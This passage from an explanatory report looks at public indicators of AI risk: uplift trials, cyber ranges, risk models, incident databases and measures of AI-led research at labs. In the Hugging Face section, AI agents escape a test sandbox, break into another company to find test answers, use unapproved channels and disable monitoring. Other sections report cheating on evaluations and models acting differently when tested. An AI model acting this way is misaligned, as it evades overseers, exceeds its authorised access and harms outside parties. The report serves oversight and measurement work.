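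Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI models probably helped a little, might not have helped at all, and very likely did not triple the chance of success. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

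Computer-based tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. The tasks consisted of questions, written answers and programming, so they didn't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive. The sample was also small, with ten people doing all the question-based and written tasks. Still, AI can help novices a lot with computer-based tasks and only a little in the laboratory, and anyone who saw only the first result would overestimate the danger.

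The laboratory result applies to novices using models from mid-2025. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who may get more out of a model, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### A network that AISI expected to hold for longer

In cyber security, a model can do the harmful work itself, so testers don't need human participants. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Unlike most such exercises, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for the attacker to find, and its security controls are stronger than those of AISI's earlier ranges.

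OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded without human help in every run it completed. So did GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

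AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version would not get the same help. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network. A company with alert defenders might have caught the attack. Thesis9 also reports that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, but that one error is unlikely to explain so large a jump, from no successes to 12 out of 12, especially since GPT-6 Astra also solved the range.

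The result quickly reached policymakers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), said organizations must reassess their resilience now. Most people can understand that a machine broke into a well-protected network for $50, far more than could make sense of a loss of 0.70.

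### Tripwires and limit evals

The idea that a test result should trigger a response dates back to at least 2024. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky described commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. He called X a tripwire. It had to be linked to a plausible way of causing damage on the order of $10 billion or more, and to require safeguards that take a long time to prepare.

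Karnofsky suggested six tripwires. Two concerned help with chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programs. Two concerned cyberattacks, one concerned much cheaper mass persuasion, and one concerned the automation of AI research.

Karnofsky noticed that companies mostly used tests far easier than the tripwires. Low scores on these were reassuring, but once models passed, the tests would no longer show how close the danger was. He proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. His example was testing whether a model could guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model passed even that, nobody would have a practical way to show that it was safe, and developers should act as if it might have crossed the tripwire.

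By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance as tripwires. As Karnofsky had predicted, the easy tests stopped being informative. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, wrote for METR that companies could once rule out biological risks by showing that models did worse than experts. By early 2025, one OpenAI model had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

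The laboratory trial came close to Karnofsky's example of a limit eval, and it showed why companies can't rely on such tests before each release. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that companies run in between. If a trial shows more danger than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. It can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the trial would have to happen before such a model is released.

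Zero Energy is the nearest equivalent in cyber security, and two models have passed it. By Karnofsky's reasoning, testers should now assume that these models may be able to do serious damage with their safeguards off. So far, officials have responded by advising defenders. No law automatically requires action in response to a result on AISI's range.

### The nearest thing to a public series

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and first published its trends in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government (2025) said it wanted to improve public understanding and cut through hype. The report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. AISI has published later results in separate posts, often when an important new model was released.

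Of these, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, comes closest to a time series. It applies time horizons to hacking, with a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best horizon doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

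AISI checked the 4.7-month doubling time by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks at the same success rate. The two organizations' different tasks gave similar results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on a single laboratory.

To keep the results comparable, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Newer models can benefit from far more, so the limit understates what they can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and AISI had human timings for only a few attempts at those tasks. The series therefore measures older models better than the newest ones, which people most want to know about.

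AISI also measures how far models that anyone can download lag behind the frontier. In July 2026 it put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This number may be more useful to the public than the horizon itself, because it is a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download an equally capable model and avoid the safeguards on a company's servers. AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap holds, a downloadable equivalent would arrive in early 2027.

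### From a score to a probability

These results measure capability, not risk. The risk from a model that breaks into a test network also depends on whether someone uses it against a real one, gets past the defenses and causes damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to model these steps.

1. Choose attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.

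2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must all succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.

3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past attacks and expert reviews.

4. For each step, pick a benchmark with tasks that resemble it, and rank the tasks from easiest to hardest.

5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty.

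6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges many times over.

The benchmark score enters at step 5. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given programming task is the hardest its model can reliably solve. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. For each answer, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Analysts then fill in the values between the tasks.

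The following numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks. Experts put the chance of getting into a company's network at 30 percent if the hardest task the model can solve is task 20, and at 50 percent if it is task 30. For a model that can solve everything up to task 25, the estimate is then 40 percent. The table extends this calculation to a chain of three steps in an imaginary type of ransom attack.

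| Invented quantity | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of then causing damage before defenders react | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 3% | 9% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 27 |
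| Average damage per attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $54 million |

The model's place on the benchmark, task 25, is the only measurement in the right-hand column. Experts supplied the rest. With the same benchmark score, the expected damage would be $31.5 million if a more skeptical group put the first two steps at 30 and 35 percent, and $90 million if a more worried group put them at 50 and 60 percent.

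Murray and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. Their calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more criminals would probably join in if attacks became easier. It uses averages, so it probably understates the risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. It also gives more weight to kinds of attack that have happened before. Building one full risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using AI models instead. When estimating how useful a model with top marks on one hacking benchmark would be, the AI models gave more pessimistic answers than people did.

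The exercise is still worth doing, because people who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree on. Later evidence can also prove a numerical forecast wrong, for example if a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses don't change. This check is hardly possible for biological weapons, because there have been so few attacks.

In biology, forecasters have guessed at the whole chain at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak caused by people to be twice as likely. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 trial and one another's answers, but the factor of two is still an informed opinion that could be wrong.

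### What an average hides

The *Systemic Risk Index* is meant to turn many tests into grades the public can read. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,188 test items in 19 public benchmarks and applied it to 18 models. They sorted the benchmarks into the four risks that the EU's code of practice for AI developers treats as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The index, on which a higher score is safer, mainly measures how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas AISI's ranges measure what a model can do.

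For each item, the researchers reworded the request in several ways and also placed it in an invented workplace with documents and a backstory. A model's average score covers all these versions, while its worst-case score counts only the least safe response to each item. For each of the 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points lower than its average score.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
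|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.7 are practically tied on average, but Llama is about 14 points behind the other two in the worst case. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it works, so the worst case is more relevant to misuse.

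Part of the drop, however, comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. Suppose a model responds safely nine times out of ten, at random, and faces five versions of each request. Its average score is 90, but it responds safely to all five versions only 59 percent of the time. With ten versions, this falls to 35 percent. Worst-case scores therefore can't be compared between tests that use different numbers of versions. Some rewordings also changed the request. A human checker judged that 83 percent of a sample of rewordings kept the original harm, but only 67 percent of those about manipulation did.

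Even the worst-case score is a mean of the worst responses over all items. In one view of the index, Anthropic scores 73.5 overall, the simple average of 85.7 for weapons, 75.4 for loss of control, 73.3 for cyberattacks and 59.8 for manipulation, so good behavior on weapons offsets worse behavior on manipulation.

Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is capability on a scale to 100 and *w* is the weight that the user gives to capability, then:

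score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, while a weak one has scores of 60 and 20. If capability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the strong model leads by 85 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, the weak one leads by 69 to 58. Both rankings are defensible, because a very capable model that seldom misbehaves can still do more harm when it does. The index at least shows people that the ranking depends on the choice of *w*, which a single published grade would hide.

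Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the index and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and twenty said they knew whether a higher or lower score was better. Only ten said they understood what the score does not represent. This was a small group of volunteers who rated their own understanding, so actual understanding may be lower.

### What breaks a series

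Dangerous-capability scores from different years are hard to compare because the tests keep changing. They change for several reasons, the most basic being that models solve them. When that happens, the scores also can no longer be linked to a risk model, because the experts' answers cover nothing beyond the hardest task on the list.

AISI keeps replacing its ranges with harder ones. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December AISI was reporting on a harder range, Zero Energy. Success rates would fall each time AISI introduced a harder range, so an indicator has to track which ranges models can complete. Results can also differ between versions of the same model. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range that no model had completed before.

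Testers sometimes have to change their methods for safety. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. It paused its riskiest tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, so a model tested under the new rules may score lower than it would have before. Cheating can raise scores, and in July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test.

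A dangerous-capability score depends on whether the model's safeguards are on during the test. Testing with safeguards off measures what a thief could do with the model, or what a similar downloadable model will soon offer, while testing with them on measures what a customer can do today. If a developer improves its filters, the safeguards-on score would fall and the safeguards-off score would stay the same. A public series needs both scores, clearly labeled, because a single line that switched between them would be meaningless.

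Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check these scores. An attacker could learn from a detailed biology test which steps are hardest and what a right answer looks like, and published questions also end up in training data. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and scores but keep harmful responses off the public site. For the most dangerous subjects, the public may have to accept a score from a trusted tester without seeing the questions. This can work if at least two testers with separate secret tests report their results, as AISI did when it compared its cyber trend with METR's.

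Developers have another reason to keep results private. According to Emmerson and colleagues, companies typically decide internally which benchmarks appear in their reports and how to combine them. A company that runs 20 tests and publishes the 12 most reassuring results hasn't lied, but its report can't be compared with last year's or a rival's. The laboratory trial avoided this problem because its researchers registered their main outcome before they saw any data, so they had to report it even though the result was close to zero. AI companies could likewise publish their list of tests before a model is finished and then report every result.

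## Incident counts: what databases of AI harm record

Incident databases record harm that has already happened outside the laboratory, while dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do. The recorded incidents include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and people losing their savings to a scam that used a faked video. A yearly total is easy to understand, and nobody has to argue about whether the harm is possible, but a change in the total is much harder to interpret.

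### How three databases find incidents

The database journalists quote most often is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit. Booth (2026) describes it in TIME as a crowd-sourced store of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. According to Our World in Data, the yearly count covers cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm".

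The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to find events in news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor then selects events that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard. In an incident, an AI system leads to harm such as injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. In a hazard, an AI system could plausibly have led to such harm.

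AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human editors but covers more, including automated systems that use no AI and public disputes in which nobody has yet shown any harm.

The AIID has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. The AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November, nearly twelve times that number. AIAAIC was once the usual source for Stanford University's annual AI Index, whose 2023 edition reported 26 times as many cases for 2021 as for 2012. The next edition switched to the AIID, so the two editions' figures come from different lists.

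All three databases depend heavily on the press, so they miss harm that no reporter hears about. Human editors also miss news in languages they can't read. Software can cover more languages, but it counts a fraud twice if it fails to match a Serbian article with an English one about the same fraud. Even if every article were read and matched correctly, someone would have to decide whether a hundred fake advertisements with the same celebrity's face are one incident or a hundred.

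Counting methods and past totals also change. The OECD monitor used the method described in *Event Registry data* only until November 2024, so a jump in its count around that date may not reflect a real change in incidents. The AIID's totals for past years keep growing as editors add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. The AI Index first reported 123 incidents for 2023. A year later it reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4 percent, which implies that the 2023 figure had risen to 149.

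Editors' choices affect shorter periods even more. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that 108 new entries were added between November 2025 and January 2026. The entry numbering implies another 109 over the next three months, followed by 148 from May to July. But Atherton explains that the 148 include older reports the editors were working through and a batch of entries from Kosovo. A reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that AI harm had risen by a third in one quarter.

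### Incidents per user, per article or per flight

Suppose a database records 300 chatbot incidents in a year when 100 million people use chatbots, and 900 in a later year when 500 million do. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 40 percent, from 3 incidents per million users to 1.8. The rate would matter to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, while the total would matter more to a court or hospital that deals with the consequences.

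The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million in December 2024 to about 800 million in October 2025. Together, these figures suggest that incidents per user fell by roughly 40 percent.

This is a poor estimate, however, because many incidents involve cars, cameras or image generators unrelated to ChatGPT. It also gives the same weight to a person who asks one question a week and a programmer who runs a team of AI agents all day. For agents, hours of unsupervised work would be a better denominator, but only the companies have that figure.

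The OECD divides its incident count by the total number of news events about AI, a figure anyone can calculate. It reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation of the monitor's data, instead describes the share as stable while the number of incidents rises. Either way, the share measures what journalists choose to write about, so a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making any system safer.

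Aviation has a much better count. International rules define an accident narrowly, as an event in which someone is killed or seriously hurt, or the aircraft is badly damaged or goes missing. Countries must notify one another of accidents and investigate them, and airlines know how many flights they operate. The International Air Transport Association could therefore report a rate of 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024, including seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. A change in press interest would be unlikely to explain a rise in that rate.

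### Software flaws: a count that doubled because people searched harder

Even a well-established count can mislead when people search harder for cases. Since 1999, the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has numbered each newly disclosed software security flaw. On November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for the year so far (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). CVE.ICU's count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

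VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of these flaws had been in the software for years, so finding them is partly good news because developers can now repair them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the rise to structural changes in reporting, and according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organizations can now issue CVE numbers. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the count down by reporting organization, which helps show where such changes matter.

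VulnCheck also tracks which flaws attackers have used. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in that period. The ratio had peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023 and was 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It was again about 1.4 percent in mid-November.

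If the exploited share stays at 1.4 percent, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's total by mid-November as 1,363. If VulnCheck counted these in the same way as the 495, the number of newly exploited flaws rose from about 83 a month in the first half of the year to nearly 200 a month afterward. Google's separate count has much lower totals but also shows an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

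There is no sign yet that the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than others. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication also hardly changed. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers also often take months or years to use a flaw, so they may still exploit more of the recent ones.

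The total, the share and the number of exploited flaws could therefore each lead to a different headline. Zero Day Clock shows published and exploited flaws as "Two counts, never one ratio", because wider access to CVE numbers has inflated only the count of published flaws. The number of exploited flaws is the most useful of the three for judging danger, although it arrives late and misses undetected attacks.

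### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

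Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the agents had coordinated through unapproved channels and had accessed other outside services. OpenAI said no human had directed the dangerous actions and called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behavior.

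California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about the danger (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

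The state still has to prove these claims in court. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The two companies' accounts agree that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The lawsuit is about what OpenAI knew, what it told people and whether it broke the law.

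An incident database could record the whole affair as one incident, as it would a fraudulent advertisement, or it could count each outside service separately. If it counted every loss of control that Bonta alleges, that one company's tests would add more than a fifth to the AIID's total for 2025.

Weighting incidents by severity would help the counts reflect harm. Suppose 2,000 small frauds cost $5,000 each in one year, and a single cyberattack costs another $90 million. The attack raises the number of incidents by 0.05 percent but the total damage from $10 million to $100 million. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort AIID entries and assess how severe the harm was, because there are too many entries for people to review carefully.

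But the Hugging Face intrusion would also rank low on damage, since nobody was hurt and the known losses were small. It matters because it showed that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack another company without a person telling them to. A severity scale therefore needs a second score for how badly an event could have ended.

The nuclear industry rates events by severity on a scale from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as serious as the one below. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if enough safety barriers failed. A public indicator could give the number of AI incidents at each level of a similar scale, so that thousands of minor cases would not hide a serious one.

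### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, whether or not journalists find out about them. Both laws use compute thresholds to determine which models are covered.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty applies since | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Reports go to | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
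| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What the public will see | No duty to publish the reports | An anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 |

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives more exact deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but an amendment has postponed the main duties for these systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

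SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on the summary. It also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of one, counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

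The Hugging Face intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, so it could qualify only as a case of deception, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it does. California's first official summary could therefore omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

### Near misses as an earlier signal

A common objection to incident counts is that they come too late for the worst harms. If an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 26 percent. These figures assume that the risk stays the same, but AI systems change so quickly that a past without catastrophes is even weaker evidence about the future.

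Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can provide a warning in time to act. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report such mistakes. It had NASA run the system so that pilots and controllers would not have to report to their own regulator.

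Near misses also preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI, an agent first got around the limits on internet access on May 26, and one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders of the security response did not realize how significant the agents' communication was, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

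The earliest of these signals came more than six weeks before the intrusion. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May within 15 days, regulators would have known roughly a month before the intrusion. But a report on the June alert would not have been due until July 12, when the attack was already under way. A useful deadline for near misses may have to be much shorter. Warnings are also easier to recognize afterward, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts led to nothing.

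A count of near misses can mislead if it covers the wrong kind. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, although that rate was a poor measure of explosion risk. Similarly, a fall in chatbot errors would be weak evidence that the risk of losing control of AI agents had fallen. The relevant near misses are those in which an agent escapes a test environment, disables a monitor or gains unauthorized access.

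Companies have reasons not to report near misses. A company with better monitoring will find more of them and appear less safe than one that doesn't check. Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. According to Newsday, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In aviation, people who promptly report an unintentional mistake are protected from some penalties, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could keep reports of near misses confidential while still letting states and victims sue over actual harm.

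The count would also need to be expressed as a rate, such as escapes per million agent runs. OpenAI did something similar in its August account, which charts how often agents communicated without permission during one training run. The rate rose as training went on. OpenAI made the chart by rechecking old records with improved monitors. If companies did this each time their monitors improved, readers could tell a real increase from better detection.

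Such a series would still count only the near misses that monitors catch. The incident timeline published by Globaia links to METR and Redwood's investigation and warns that a later group of agents could hide the evidence of what it did. It also quotes someone who doubts that people will get "such a clear warning shot before it’s too late". A fall in near misses could mean that agents had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection. To tell which, testers could plant known violations in the records and publish the share that the monitors find.

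## How much AI research is done by AI: measures from inside the labs

Incident counts describe harm that has already happened, and forecasts from capability scores assume that research will continue at its past pace. That assumption is now doubtful because developers use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If this speeds up research, time horizons, the ECI and pretraining loss will all change faster than their past trends suggest. For example, a company might expect a dangerous model in two years and need 18 months to prepare safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles, the model will arrive after one year, six months before the safeguards are ready.

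Better models may also speed up the research that produces still better ones. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI develops the next generation of AI entirely on its own. Measuring how far companies have moved in that direction could warn of faster progress before it shows up in finished models. But public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

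Experiments have become less useful for this purpose. METR used to run randomized trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reports that the trials had become unreliable by February 2026 because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures for tracking development inside frontier labs: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's first figures.

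The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part, and rises through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. At AL5, AI needs no people. Anthropic applied the scale in four steps.

1. It sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.

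2. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.

3. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.

4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

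The jump from 1 to 26 percent may overstate how much changed in those six months. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work across it. Publishing the share at every level, instead of only the share that AI leads, would show whether this happened.

For the second measure, Anthropic reported on two monitoring systems. One checks each action before an AI agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so most urgent. A fall in the share of blocked actions would be as ambiguous as a fall in near misses. The number of transcripts that people read is easier to interpret. If it stays at 50 while agents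 do more work, oversight depends increasingly on other AI systems.

The third measure is the share of compute for AI research and development that goes to safety research. At Anthropic, this was about 6 percent during a single week in July, or about 12 percent counting only research done by AI. Anthropic called these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for its safety filters. It also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety.

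A small percentage measured over one week can also shift easily. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4 percent, even though safety work hasn't been cut. If another 10 of the original 100 units serve both safety and other purposes, a company that counts them as safety can report 16 percent instead of 6. The figure would be more useful as a yearly average with a fixed definition of safety research.

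### Claude as the grader

Claude investigated the tasks and graded how much of the work it had done. A separate Claude model gave the final grade so that no model approved its own account, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. If Claude tends to overrate its contribution, the grader probably does too.

The records could also bias the result in the same direction. An agent leaves a detailed log of everything it does, while a researcher may choose the next experiment after a conversation that nobody writes down. A grader that works from documents will have records of most of the agent's work but miss some of the researcher's. Human graders could also be biased, and they would take far longer to study 15,000 tasks.

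Anthropic could check the grades by having people and another company's model rate a random sample of the same tasks, then publishing how often the ratings agree. If the series runs for years and a new Claude model takes over the grading, it should also regrade some old tasks. Otherwise, a change of grader could look like a change in the research. The list of tasks will also need updating as researchers stop doing some kinds of work and take up others. Statisticians face the same problem with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, and they usually price the old and new baskets side by side for a while.

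*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd said that other methods give similar dates. But the data series is short and Claude graded it, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

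### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Even a perfectly accurate share wouldn't show how much faster research has become. Work that AI hasn't accelerated still takes as long as before and holds up the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the whole project takes 28 days and is only about 3.6 times as fast. The table gives the overall speedup for other shares of the work.

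| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

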